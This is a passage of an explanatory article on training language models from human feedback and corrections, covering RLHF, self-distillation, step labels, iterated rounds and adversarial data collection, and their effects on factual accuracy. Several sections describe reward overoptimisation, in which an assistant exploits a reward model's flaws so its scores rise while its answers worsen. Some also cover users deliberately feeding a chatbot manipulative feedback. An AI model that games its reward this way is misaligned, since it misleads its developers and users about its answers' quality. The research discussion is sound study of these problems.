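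If forgetting is the cause, developers may be able to reduce it. The 2026 paper proposes a form of self-distillation, which limits how far the model's output probabilities drift during training, and reports that the model learned new facts with fewer errors on old ones. Freezing some of the weights also reduced errors, but the model didn't retain the new facts. So fine-tuning can teach a model facts, but simply training it on a long list of corrections may make it less accurate elsewhere.

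Reinforcement learning seems to help models recall facts they already store. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) describes training two Qwen3 models this way and testing them on facts left out of that training. The models got better at recalling common facts they had previously failed to retrieve. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) also presents reinforcement learning as a way to improve access to stored knowledge. Its test forbids reasoning steps, so any improvement should come mainly from better recall.

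These results complicate the rule that a share of zero stays at zero. The formula treats each question separately, but a model uses the same weights for all of them, so training on one set of questions can improve its recall on others. Recall also depends on how the model searches for a fact. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models performed 6.9% worse on factual questions when the researchers made them skip their usual reasoning. A fact that never appears in a model's answers may therefore still be in its weights. But *Beyond Reasoning* based its reward on whether the answer was correct, a more reliable signal than a user's opinion.

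### One score for several qualities

A critic who compares two answers responds to their tone, length and confidence as well as their facts, and the reward model has to combine all of this into one number. According to Chaudhari and colleagues, a basic assumption of RLHF is that a single numerical score can express what a user wants. They also warn that reward models give inaccurate scores to answers unlike those in their training data. Training the assistant harder to maximise its scores can lead it to produce such answers, and beyond some point its scores may rise while its answers get worse, which is called reward overoptimisation.

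Even an accurate record of what critics prefer can favour the wrong answer. Suppose 30% of critics know that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 and always choose the answer that gives that date. The other 70% don't know, and 80% of the time they choose a longer, more confident answer that gives 1867. The correct answer then wins only 44% of the comparisons (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20). The Bradley-Terry formula doesn't distinguish critics who know the date from those who don't, so it puts the correct answer's score 0.24 below the wrong one's. At β = 2, the share of correct answers falls from 40% to 29%.

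The assistant could please both groups by giving the correct date in a long, confident answer. But critics can see an answer's style in every comparison, while they notice factual errors only in some. Suppose a confident style therefore adds 1.5 to an answer's score and the correct date adds only 0.2. If confident answers are initially no more or less likely to be correct than others, then at β = 1 the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 82% and the share of correct answers from 40% to 45%.

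## Learning from corrections and written critiques

Unlike a comparison, a correction or written critique can identify the mistake itself. The developer still has to use that information to change the model's weights, and the methods for doing so differ in how much else they change.

### Fine-tuning on repaired answers

The simplest method is to add the question and the repaired answer to the fine-tuning examples. If the critic left only a critique, somebody first has to write the repair. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, gave this job to a language model. Applied to the Suez Canal question, their method, imitation learning from language feedback, has five steps:

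1. The assistant answers the question and gives the year as 1867.
2. A critic writes, "The canal opened in 1869, not 1867."
3. A language model reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes several revised answers.
4. A language model picks the revision that best incorporates the critique.
5. The developer fine-tunes the assistant to produce that revision from the question alone.

The last step omits the critique because future users won't supply one. Training minimises −log(probability of the revision given the question), so the assistant has to learn to answer 1869 without a critique.

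Scheurer and colleagues tested the method on summaries of Reddit posts. Experienced annotators read 5,000 summaries by a version of GPT-3 and described the most important fault in each, which could be a factual error, an omission or a lack of coherence. They also wrote their own summaries of the same posts. Collecting the data and judging the results cost $40,000.

After GPT-3 was trained for one round on the revised summaries, human judges preferred its summaries to the annotators' 31.3% of the time. Training on the annotators' own summaries gave 28.9%, and training on the unrevised model summaries gave 27.3%. These differences are small given the standard error of 1.7 points on each figure. Combining critiques with comparisons produced a larger gain. When a reward model picked the best of 64 summaries by the model trained on revisions, judges preferred its choice to the annotators' summary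 50.8% of the time. These figures measure overall preference, which depends only partly on accuracy.

The revisions made better training examples than the annotators' summaries, even though judges thought the annotators' summaries were better. Scheurer and colleagues found that GPT-3 already gave the revisions a higher probability before training, which probably made them easier to imitate. Gekhman and colleagues' experiment with half-known facts is consistent with this explanation.

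However, many revisions did not fix the fault described in the critique. Crowdworkers found that the chosen revision fixed the most important fault 57.4% of the time, compared with 49.6% for a revision picked at random and 30.8% for one written without the critique. If the training examples were similar, more than 40% of them still contained the fault that the annotator had described. Smaller models of that period could hardly use feedback. When told to remove up to three specific words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model produced exactly the right result 38.5% of the time and the next largest 8.2%. Qwen3-8B's repairs of planted errors suggest that small models have improved greatly since then.

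### Repairs that users make for themselves

Some users correct a model's answer because they need it to work. Programmers do this routinely with tools that suggest code at the cursor. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe how they trained one such tool on its users' finished code. More than 10,000 people at Tencent Cloud used it daily, each triggering an average of 273 suggestions.

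Echo treats the code before and after the cursor as two fixed markers. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes one of the markers, Echo takes the code between them as the answer the tool should have given. Another language model shortens this code to the length of a single suggestion, and a checking step removes faulty or unsafe examples. The researchers then fine-tuned a model with 6.7 billion weights on 50,000 examples, fewer than the tool's users generate in an average half hour.

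Over five months, the share of suggestions that programmers inside the company accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 25.01% of suggestions from the model trained without Echo and 37.55% from the one trained with it. The researchers kept improving their data processing over the same period, so the rise inside the company reflects that work as well as the users' repairs.

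Acceptance can also rise when a tool makes fewer suggestions. Echo's training data include cases where the right output is no suggestion, and the researchers found that too many of these made the model overly reluctant to suggest code. But reluctance can't explain the whole gain, because the share of all code that came from the tool also rose, from 35.2% to 38.3% inside the company.

It is harder to tell whether the code became more correct, because the researchers deliberately gave little weight to standard programming tests, and acceptance shows only that a programmer was willing to use a suggestion. They also warn that a user's final code may be a "compromise", such as a quick workaround. A programmer who accepts a suggestion without noticing its bug may turn that bug into a training example.

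### Keeping the error alongside its repair

Fine-tuning on a corrected answer shows the model what to write but not what to avoid. A developer can instead keep the faulty answer and train a reward model to prefer the corrected one. If the two differ only in a date, for example, the reward model can't learn from them to favor longer or more confident answers, as it could from two answers written independently.

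OpenAI made such pairs for GPT-4 without asking people to find each mistake. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), human trainers ranked GPT-4's answers to provide data for its reward model. To reduce closed-domain hallucinations, in which a model adds facts to a text that it should only be summarising or quoting, OpenAI supplemented these rankings with comparisons that GPT-4 generated itself:

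1. GPT-4 answers a prompt.
2. It reads its answer and lists any hallucinations. If it finds none, the prompt yields no pair.
3. It rewrites the answer without the hallucinations on the list.
4. It checks the new answer in the same way. If it finds no hallucinations, OpenAI keeps the original and the rewrite as a pair. Otherwise the process repeats, up to five times.

Having GPT-4 check its own output suits closed-domain errors because the evidence is in the prompt. If an article never mentions when the canal opened, GPT-4 can reread the article and find that it added the date in its summary. The check would be much weaker for a question about the world, because a model that wrongly dates the canal's opening to 1867 may repeat the mistake when it checks its answer. For those errors, OpenAI relied on ChatGPT answers that users had marked as not factual.

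Jin and colleagues' method, reinforcement learning from human interaction (RLHI), turns users' follow-up messages into preference pairs for training. The researchers took WildChat conversations in which users had asked ChatGPT to try again and explained what they wanted. To avoid training on OpenAI's output, they replaced ChatGPT's answers with new ones from a small Llama model. The same model then revised its answers using the users' messages, and the researchers trained it with DPO to prefer the revisions. Because the users had been responding to ChatGPT's answers, their complaints may not always have applied to the Llama answers being revised.

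Another model, OpenAI's o3, compared the Llama model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and preferred the Llama model's 32.5% of the time before training and 52.0% afterwards. When the researchers instead trained the model on answers rewritten from scratch, without the user's message, the figure was 46.3%, so the users' messages accounted for less than a third of the gain. Ten human participants also preferred the trained model to the original 72.6% of the time, but neither they nor o3 were checking facts.

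Training on conversations with 1,268 users worked better than training on about the same amount of data from ten users. Training on pairs of original and revised responses also worked better than fine-tuning on the revisions alone, which Jin and colleagues attribute to the lack of bad examples in fine-tuning.

Filtering mattered even more. The researchers discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original answers, along with other low-quality examples. Training with filtering raised results by 23.4 points on WildChat conversations and 17.7 points on standard instruction-following tests, compared with 2.5 and 3.3 points without it. Much of the benefit therefore depended on using an existing reward model to select which human feedback to train on.

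All of this training used a fixed collection of old conversations. The trained model never answered the users again, so nobody could object to any new mistakes. Jin and colleagues expect that a live loop, in which a deployed model keeps learning from its own conversations, would bring major gains, but they didn't test one.

### Labelling each step of an answer

Reasoning can reach the right answer through incorrect steps. Suppose an assistant writes that work on the Suez Canal began in 1857 and the canal opened in 1867, so construction took ten years. Ten is correct, but both dates are two years too early. A reward based only on the final answer would reinforce both errors. It would also penalise the correct steps in a response whose final answer was wrong, as a thumbs-down does.

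Step labels avoid both problems. A trainer marks each step as correct or incorrect, and the developer trains a process reward model to predict those marks. The model estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplying these probabilities is one way to score the whole answer. For the earlier answer that the canal took eight years to build, probabilities of 0.98, 0.10 and 0.95 for the three steps would give a score of 0.09, and the low score would clearly come from the second step.

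The best-known experiment of this kind is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), whose dataset, PRM800K, contains people's judgements of the individual steps in models' solutions to maths problems. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) cites it and a 2022 study as evidence that rewards for individual steps work better in mathematics than one reward per problem.

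Jin and colleagues used the error locations in these PRM800K labels to simulate users who pointed out faulty steps. All the training conversations were about maths, yet the model's score also rose from 26.3% to 33.1% on GPQA, a test of advanced science, and from 44.9% to 50.1% on MMLU-Pro. The researchers compared the model only before and after training, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement came from the hints rather than from a second attempt at each problem.

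Step labels require more work from critics, who have to read the whole solution. A mathematician can often check a step by reasoning from the one before, but a critic checking a historical date has to look it up.

### Rereading an answer after an objection

Kleine Buening and colleagues developed a method for models to learn from a user's objection without step labels or a corrected answer. The method is a form of self-distillation and relies on the fact that models often do better once they have seen the user's next message.

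After a user objects, the training program adds the objection to the original prompt, with a note that it is a future message that should guide the answer. The model then rereads its original answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates how likely it would now be to write each token. The program compares this with the probability without the objection:

token score = log(probability with the objection / probability without it)

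Both probabilities depend on the conversation and the earlier tokens in the answer. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and requests a YES or NO answer. The assistant replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The invented probabilities below show how the calculation could work for the first three tokens.

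| Token | Without the objection | With the objection | Token score |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.25 |
| the comma | 0.60 | 0.05 | −2.48 |
| water | 0.80 | 0.40 | −0.69 |

The model should still answer YES, so that token becomes slightly more likely. The comma gets the largest penalty because the answer should have ended before it. A thumbs-down would have counted against all three tokens. After training, the model should be more likely to stop after YES even when nobody has complained.

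Training reduces the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities with and without the objection. Each update treats the probabilities with the objection as a fixed target.

If a user objected that the canal opened in 1869, the same calculation would lower the probability that the model answers 1867. As in RLHF, the probability of the correct date would rise little if the model almost never produced it.

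The theory behind the method also connects it to RLHF. The token scores in an answer add up to the log-ratio for the whole answer. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, under idealised assumptions about users and models, this total equals the user's unstated reward for the answer minus a normalising term. Even under these assumptions, the method trains the model to give users the answers they want, which may not be true.

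In one study, researchers trained Qwen3 models on about 50,000 exchanges from a part of WildChat in which users often expressed dissatisfaction or asked for changes. Qwen3-8B's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares models' answers to general requests, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score rose more, from 37.9% to 46.1%, but its score on a set of hard maths and coding prompts fell from 9.0% to 7.8%.

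The choice of conversations made some difference. When the researchers trained Qwen3-8B on randomly chosen conversations, its AlpacaEval score rose only to 50.7%, and its score on the hard prompts fell from 14.0% to 13.4%. Messages that changed the subject did little harm. If a user asked for an email and then for 27 × 4, the token scores for the email were close to zero.

As a control, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B to imitate the assistants' answers in the same conversations. Its MMLU-Pro score fell from 58.1% to 51.2%, whereas self-distillation left it almost unchanged at 58.0%. Many of the answers came from older, weaker models and had often dissatisfied users. The gains from self-distillation therefore came from the users' reactions, not from copying the answers.

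The method changes a model's style much more than its knowledge. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a simulated user who liked a concise, casual style. After 50 exchanges, a judge that knew the user's taste preferred the trained model's summaries more than 85% of the time. When the researchers reversed the user's taste after 250 exchanges, the model's summaries soon changed to match.

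### Critiques that follow the model's own steps

Users' objections are usually short, so Kara and Ersoy asked whether a more detailed critique would make self-distillation work better. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 282 difficult maths problems in three ways. The first used only a reward based on whether the final answer was right. The other two used self-distillation but replaced the user's objection with either a complete reference solution or a step-by-step critique.

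A larger model, QwQ-32B, wrote the critiques using the problem, the reference solution and the small model's attempt. Its instructions were to copy correct steps word for word and change incorrect ones as little as possible. The table gives the results on 30 test problems, each of which the small model attempted 12 times.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Most common answer correct | At least one correct answer |
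|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong reward | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

Average accuracy was 16.11 points higher with the critiques than with the right-or-wrong reward, and 5.27 points higher than with the reference solutions. These leads are uncertain because the test was small. In the last column, the critiques' lead over the reference solutions is a single problem. Kara and Ersoy also reported each method's best result during training, chosen separately for each measure, which tends to exaggerate performance on a small test. At the end of training, self-distillation led the right-or-wrong reward by only about 8 points in average accuracy.

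The token scores plausibly explain why the critiques worked better. A reference solution may reach the right answer by a different route, with different wording and symbols. After reading it, a model becomes less likely to write its own solution, even if its own is correct. In the examples that Kara and Ersoy examined, the reference solution produced negative scores throughout a fully correct attempt, while the critique produced positive scores for correct steps and strongly negative ones near the error.

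This depended on the critic model copying the correct steps. When it wrote only that a step was correct, without repeating the step, the tokens in that step tended to get negative scores. When an attempt went wrong from the start, the critic model had to write a whole new solution, so its critique worked much like a reference solution.

This critic model differed greatly from the people who criticise a released assistant. QwQ-32B, whose weights stayed frozen during training, was about 19 times the size of the model it corrected, had the reference solution, and judged only problems that it could solve. Users usually have no reference solution, and few would copy out every correct step of an answer before changing the wrong one. The experiment shows how useful a reliable and carefully formatted critique can be, but the gain from ordinary users' objections may be much smaller. It also suggests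 that a developer who pays experts for corrections should ask them to edit the faulty part and leave the rest unchanged.

### Critiques that models ignore

Every method that uses critiques or objections needs a model that can act on them. *Feedback Friction* (2025) describes models that resist outside feedback. The researchers ruled out the models' confidence, their familiarity with the data and the complexity of the reasoning as causes, but couldn't find the mechanism. Changing how the models sampled their answers helped only modestly. The researchers suggest training models specifically to accept feedback.

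Newer models may respond better to criticism. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2026 experiment with real complaints, the larger model fixed most of the problems and the smaller one fixed about half, although the grading was unreliable.

If a model ignores a critique when revising an answer, the error remains, and fine-tuning on the revision trains the model to repeat it. Self-distillation is safer in this respect, because a critique that doesn't change the model's probabilities produces scores near zero. The model learns almost nothing from the critique, but the error doesn't become a new training example.

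### Wrong corrections

A model that accepts every correction will also accept false ones. Suppose the assistant correctly says that a canal opened in 1869 and a user insists that it was 1859. Scheurer and colleagues' method uses a model to pick the revision that best incorporates the critique, without checking whether the critique is true, so a revision that gives 1859 would score well. Their derivation also assumes that the human feedback is high quality.

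In self-distillation, the result depends on how much the user's objection changes the model's probabilities. If the model gives 1869, the correct date, the same probability with the objection in its prompt, the score is zero and nothing changes. If the objection lowers the probability from 90% to 30%, the score is −1.10, and training makes the correct date less likely for everyone who asks. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself distinguish well-meant feedback from attempts to manipulate the model. They suggest that developers could add principles for interpreting feedback to the prompt that contains the objection. The method also can't by itself detect when a well-meaning user is mistaken.

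As a model improves, wrong corrections make up a larger share of all corrections. In the earlier hypothetical example, a version with a 10% error rate received 280 objections to wrong answers and 90 to correct ones. If every objection came with a correction and the next version learned them all, it would fix up to 280 answers and spoil 90. If a later version made a tenth as many errors of each kind and users' habits stayed the same, 200 of its 100,000 answers would contain obvious errors, 800 would contain subtle ones and 99,000 would be correct. Users would object to 28 wrong answers and 99 correct ones, so learning every correction would spoil more than three answers for each one it fixed.

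## What repeated rounds of feedback do to accuracy

Critics usually like an assistant more after repeated rounds of feedback. It is less clear whether the assistant also becomes more accurate, because most projects that trained assistants in rounds measured only preference. Experiments that measured correctness in simpler models found that accuracy rises and then levels off, and that it can rise further when critics look for the current version's mistakes.

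### Why one batch of feedback wears out

Suppose a developer trains a reward model on critics' comparisons of one version's answers, then uses it to train the next version. The old version often misdated the Suez Canal, so the reward model learned to score 1869 above 1867. The new version gives the right year but sometimes adds an invented quotation from the canal's builder. Critics have never judged an answer with an invented quotation, so the reward model's score for one is unreliable. The score may be high because critics liked detailed answers in the old comparisons. If it is, and the developer keeps training without updating the reward model, invented quotations will become more common.

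*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) reports the same problem with agents that follow people's instructions in a simulated 3D world. It states that a reward model can "only offer useful judgments in the neighbourhood of the current policy", meaning that the model is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged.

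Bai and colleagues measured how reward model scores diverge from answer quality during training. They split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and then trained an assistant to score highly on the first model only. The two models gave similar scores at first, but after about 150,000 training samples, the first scored the assistant's answers higher than the second did. Because the second model wasn't used to train the assistant, the extra points probably came from flaws in the first model rather than from better answers.

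RLHF also makes a model's answers less varied, which makes new comparisons less informative. If a version gives the correct date with probability p and a single wrong date otherwise, two of its answers will give different dates with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 48% of pairs when p is 40%, but only 2% when p is 99%. This hardly matters when the version is nearly always right, but if it gives the wrong date in 99% of its answers, critics will also see both dates in only 2% of pairs, so comparisons will rarely expose the mistake. Bai and colleagues partly dealt with this by showing crowdworkers answers from several versions at once.

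### The repeated procedure

The remedy is to collect new feedback on each new version:

1. Let critics use the current version, perhaps alongside other recent ones.
2. Collect their comparisons or other judgements of its answers.
3. Add these to the feedback from earlier rounds.
4. Train a new reward model on the whole collection.
5. Train a new version to produce answers that this reward model scores highly.
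6. Test the new version, release it if it passes, and return to step 1.

Bai and colleagues call this iterated online RLHF. In step 5 they trained a new assistant each time instead of continuing to train the last one. This takes more computing, but it keeps any damage to the weights in one round from carrying over directly into the next.

The procedure keeps the reward model up to date with the assistant's answers, but it doesn't make the critics any better at checking facts.

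### Assistants trained in rounds

The best-known projects date from 2022 and 2023 and used models much weaker than today's. Bai and colleagues updated their reward models and assistants roughly once a week for about five weeks. They already had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of answers from their first assistant and 52,000 of answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several. They collected 22,000 more from the weekly versions. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting assistants to ones trained without the weekly data.

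Bai and colleagues pointed out that this comparison was not quite fair, because the weekly assistants had about 20% more data and better training settings. They trained two more assistants with the same settings and amount of data, one on 44,000 of the original comparisons and the other on about 15,000 of each of the three kinds. Crowdworkers again preferred the assistant trained on the mixture. The amount of data and the settings can't explain this preference, but the best-of-several answers, which made up a third of the mixture, still could. The crowdworkers had also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought their quality had probably improved.

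These results measured preference. The researchers also found that RLHF raised scores on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, but the assistants they tested were trained without the weekly data. Those scores therefore can't show how the repeated rounds affected accuracy.

Meta used a similar procedure for Llama 2, which it released in 2023. It collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive chat versions, V1 to V5. Meta's researchers warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it isn't trained on answers from the latest chat version, so they gathered new comparisons before each update. They compared the versions mainly using their own reward models and GPT-4 as a judge, both of which again measured preference.

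In 2022 Meta put a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 online in the United States and invited users to rate its messages. The following year it trained an update, BlenderBot 3x, on conversations and feedback from users who had agreed to share them. Some users had tried to teach the chatbot to give unhelpful or offensive replies, so the researchers had to work out whose feedback to trust. People preferred the update in conversation, and it gave safer replies to difficult messages, but neither result measures factual accuracy.

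Abramson and colleagues came closer to measuring correctness because they chose a task with a visible result. They had people ask an agent in the simulated world to build a tower, often from particular objects or in a particular place. The first round used 55,000 of these sessions, and the second added 66,000 with the improved agent. Human judges marked each agent's attempts as successes or failures. The success rate rose after each round, and after the second it was higher than that of human players. Two rounds on one task are limited evidence, and feedback generally improved the agents' physical actions more than their answers to questions.

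### Updating once, periodically or continuously

Researchers at Google DeepMind have since tested how much the timing of updates matters. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a Gemma language model with nine billion weights in four ways, using up to 200,000 comparisons:

- **One-off:** collect every comparison on the original model's answers, then train once.
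- **Periodic:** train a new version after every 25,600 comparisons and collect the next batch on its answers.
- **Continuous:** adjust both the reward model and the assistant after every 64 comparisons.
- **Continuous with chosen pairs:** do the same, but show the critic the pair of answers whose comparison should teach the reward model most.

The researchers chose these pairs by adding 100 small networks to the reward model, each of which predicted the critic's choice. The assistant wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the program selected the two on which the predictions varied most. For a question about whether a comment was positive or negative, it passed over "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." and chose "positive" and "Neutral." A critic choosing between the last two has to judge the content of the answer, so that choice is more useful for improving accuracy.

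The two continuous methods and the periodic one all did much better than one-off training. The method that chose which pairs were compared needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match one-off training on 200,000. Asghari and colleagues also estimate that with a million comparisons it would match one-off training on a billion, but they got this figure by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data.

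Frequent updates brought a problem of their own. With earlier continuous methods, performance rose for a while and then collapsed. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or make smaller changes at each step, but both remedies left performance lower than the new method's. The researchers instead changed the signal that determines how strongly each answer is reinforced:

signal = chance that the answer beats its rival − 1/2 + ε

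Here ε is a small positive number. Without it, an answer with a 70% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.20 and its rival gets −0.20. If ε is set to 0.02 for illustration, the signals become +0.22 and −0.18. This slight bias towards reinforcement was enough to prevent the collapse.

A large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback simulated the critic's choices. It also judged how often each trained model beat the original, so no people took part in the experiment. If the simulator rated confident errors too highly, a model that learned to exploit this would appear to improve. The researchers show a maths problem that the model trained once got wrong and the model trained with chosen pairs got right, but they picked it as an extreme example and reported no overall accuracy. The tenfold saving shows how quickly a model can learn a stable set of preferences,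 whether or not those preferences favour accurate answers.

### A controlled test over 20 rounds

The clearest evidence about correctness comes from an older and much smaller kind of model, which sorts text into categories instead of writing answers. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) used one such model, RoBERTa, to decide whether a sentence definitely follows from a passage. For a passage about the physicist Michael Faraday, a crowdworker wrote "Michael had at least nine uncles and/or aunts", which follows from the passage but fooled the model.

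The researchers chose ten passages from old books and collected training sentences in three ways. In the first, crowdworkers wrote sentences without seeing a model, which is how researchers usually collect such data. In the second, they saw the model's prediction for each sentence and earned a bonus for every valid sentence the model got wrong, but the model never changed. The third worked like the second, except that the researchers retrained the model after each round on everything collected so far. No crowdworker took part in more than one of the three.

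Each arm ran for 20 rounds of 550 sentences, or 11,000 in all. Other crowdworkers then labelled every sentence without seeing the writer's label. The researchers kept a sentence if the first three labellers agreed or, failing that, if four out of five did. Without this check, a sentence could seem to fool the model when the writer's label was wrong.

For the final test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 new examples about the same passages, without a model to fool. The researchers removed 21 examples on which too few crowdworkers chose the intended label. On the rest, individual crowdworkers were right 93.2% of the time.

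Training on ordinary data gave the highest accuracy for the first four rounds. That advantage then disappeared as accuracy levelled off, while models trained on sentences written to fool a model kept improving. After 20 rounds, the model trained on sentences written to fool a continually updated model reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data, which implies an accuracy of about 79% for the latter. On 979 test questions, that is roughly 153 errors compared with 206.

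The researchers compared the final models in pairs using McNemar's test, which looks at the questions that only one of the two models gets right. The updated target beat both ordinary data (p < 0.01) and the fixed target (p < 0.05), and the fixed target beat ordinary data (p < 0.05). Searching for mistakes and updating the model both seem to have helped. However, these p-values don't account for chance differences in who was recruited, since each arm ran only once and with different people.

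The researchers also trained a newer model, ALBERT, on each full set to check whether the data were useful only for RoBERTa. ALBERT scored 69.1% before this training.

| Model shown to writers | Sentences kept | Different word pairs | Average length in words | ALBERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7,684 | 23,300 | 10.1 | 83.1% |
| Fixed | 7,102 | 24,800 | 10.9 | 84.6% |
| Updated each round | 6,911 | 25,600 | 12.1 | 85.8% |

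The order was the same, but the differences were smaller. ALBERT made about 16% fewer errors with data from the updated arm than with ordinary data. The updated arm did best despite having the fewest sentences, probably because they were more varied. The word-pair counts come from samples of equal size, so they don't just reflect how much data each arm had. The sentences written against the updated model also grew more complex over the rounds, while those in the other arms did not. Ordinary sentences also contained more accidental clues. A model given the sentence without the passage could label 75.4% of them correctly, compared with 69.7% in the updated arm.

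Sentences written to fool a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones. Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value over the long run, because ordinary data had stopped helping much. A developer who could afford only a few rounds would have done better with ordinary data.

The gains from twenty rounds of feedback were also largely limited to judging statements about the ten passages used in the experiment. On two public tests of the same reading skill that used other texts, the final models from all three arms scored about the same as the original model.

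Like the people in the third arm, an assistant's users react to the current version's mistakes. But users are not usually looking for mistakes, they earn no bonus for finding them, and their complaints are not each checked by three other people. Paid trainers who try to make the latest version fail, with others checking their findings, would come closer to what worked in the experiment.

### Why a falling fooling rate misleads

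Projects like this often report the fooling rate, which is the share of critics' attempts that the model gets wrong. In Wallace and colleagues' experiment, this rate fell over the rounds for the updated model and stayed roughly level for the fixed one. The rate also depends on who is trying to fool the model and under what rules, so a fall doesn't by itself show that the model has become more accurate.

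Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three larger rounds of the same kind of task in *Adversarial NLI*, this time with three possible labels. Writers fooled the model in 18.33% of attempts in the first round, 8.07% in the second and 8.60% in the third, counting only errors that other people confirmed. Nie and colleagues say that a lower rate means a better model if annotator quality and passage difficulty stay constant. Neither is guaranteed to stay constant over several rounds, and the researchers deliberately changed the passages. The third round added news, fiction and other kinds of text. On that round's Wikipedia passages alone, the rate was 6.92%.

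They also replaced BERT with the stronger RoBERTa after the first round, so feedback did not cause all of the fall. Writers could make up to five attempts per passage in the first round and up to ten in later rounds, which may have lowered the rate further by adding attempts at the hardest cases.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy after training on standard data and on successive rounds of sentences written to fool a model. Each round's test contains only sentences that fooled that round's model. Guessing would give an accuracy of about 33%.

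| Added training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test | Standard test (MNLI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% | 90.6% |
| Round 1 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% | 90.9% |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% | 91.0% |
| All three | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% | 91.0% |

Accuracy on each round's test rose sharply only when the training data included that round. Training on the first two rounds did not improve accuracy on the third round's questions, partly because people had written those questions to fool a model already trained on the first two. But it also means that people could still find many mistakes of a new kind. Accuracy hardly changed on the standard test, which nobody had designed to fool these models.

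A model can improve more than its error rate shows if its critics also get better at finding errors. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators write about 10,000 short texts in each of four rounds to fool a model that detects hate speech. The share of texts that fooled the model fell from 54.7% in the first round to 34.3%, 27.8% and 27.7% in the next three. But the annotators also gained experience, and the researchers gave them lists of known weaknesses in round 2 and sent them to real hate sites for ideas in rounds 3 and 4. Vidgen and colleagues therefore think the rate underestimates how much the models improved.

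Testing every version on the same texts avoids most of this problem. On the round 4 test, the models used in rounds 2, 3 and 4 scored 60.9, 74.8 and 76.0 out of 100, with hateful and harmless texts weighted equally. Between rounds 2 and 3, the fooling rate fell by only 6.5 points, while the score on this fixed test rose by 14. The comparison is slightly unfair to the last model, because annotators wrote some of the round 4 texts to fool it.

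The fooling rate can also fall without any improvement in the model, because critics get tired or bored or the most skilled ones leave. Complaints from ordinary users have the same weakness and also tend to miss subtle errors.

### Forgetting what earlier rounds taught

A new round of feedback can undo improvements from an earlier one, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Meta trained the third version of Llama 2 only on answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines. Meta then included the best answers from all earlier versions in each round, and performance improved.

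Vidgen and colleagues' results show how much a developer might lose by training only on the latest complaints. A model trained on round 4 alone scored 72.3 on the round 1 test, while one trained on all the rounds and the older public data scored 90.3. The first model had not forgotten the round 1 examples, since it never saw them, but users would still see old mistakes return.

When developers keep all the earlier training data, new feedback can be too small a share of it to have much effect. Vidgen and colleagues started with about 469,000 public examples and added roughly 9,000 training examples after the first round. They repeated the first round's examples five times in the training data and the second round's a hundred times, which raised the next model's score on the round 3 test by about two points.

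Accuracy can also rise overall while falling on one kind of text. After one round of feedback, the hate speech model correctly identified 91% of hateful texts in a separate set of diagnostic tests, but only 67% of harmless ones, a lower share than before. About 65% of the first round's examples were hateful, compared with 22% of the older data, which may have made the model too likely to label text hateful. Later rounds were evenly balanced, and the final model scored 95% on hateful texts and 93% on harmless ones. Similarly, an assistant whose feedback nearly all concerned false claims might learn to label true ones false as well.

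### Why the gains shrink

Forgetting and false corrections set a limit on accuracy even if critics never stop working. Suppose each round fixes a share f of the wrong answers and spoils a share s of the correct ones. The factual error rate, e, as a share of whole answers, then changes like this:

new e = e − f × e + s × (1 − e)

If each round fixes 30% of errors (f) and spoils 2% of correct answers (s), both invented values, an initial error rate of 20% falls to 15.6% after one round, 12.6% after two, 8.2% after five and 6.5% after ten. It can't fall below s / (f + s), or 6.25%, because at that rate each round spoils as many answers as it fixes. Halving s to 1% would lower the limit to 3.2%. Doubling f to 60% would have the same effect but is probably much harder.

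In practice f is likely to fall too, because critics find the obvious errors first. Bai and colleagues saw signs that judging gets harder. Their final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices for 74% of pairs from the first assistant, 70% from the best-of-several answers and 67% from the weekly versions. When both answers are good, people and reward models have fewer differences to judge by.

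Asghari and colleagues describe diminishing returns with a curve in which the share of comparisons that the trained model loses to the original is proportional to n^(−b), where n is the number of training comparisons. Halving that share takes 1,024 times as much feedback if b is 0.1, and 32 times as much if b is 0.2. These values are only illustrations, but they show why it can be better to choose comparisons well than simply to collect more. They also cite a 2024 study that found only insignificant gains from using much more preference data with the usual RLHF methods.

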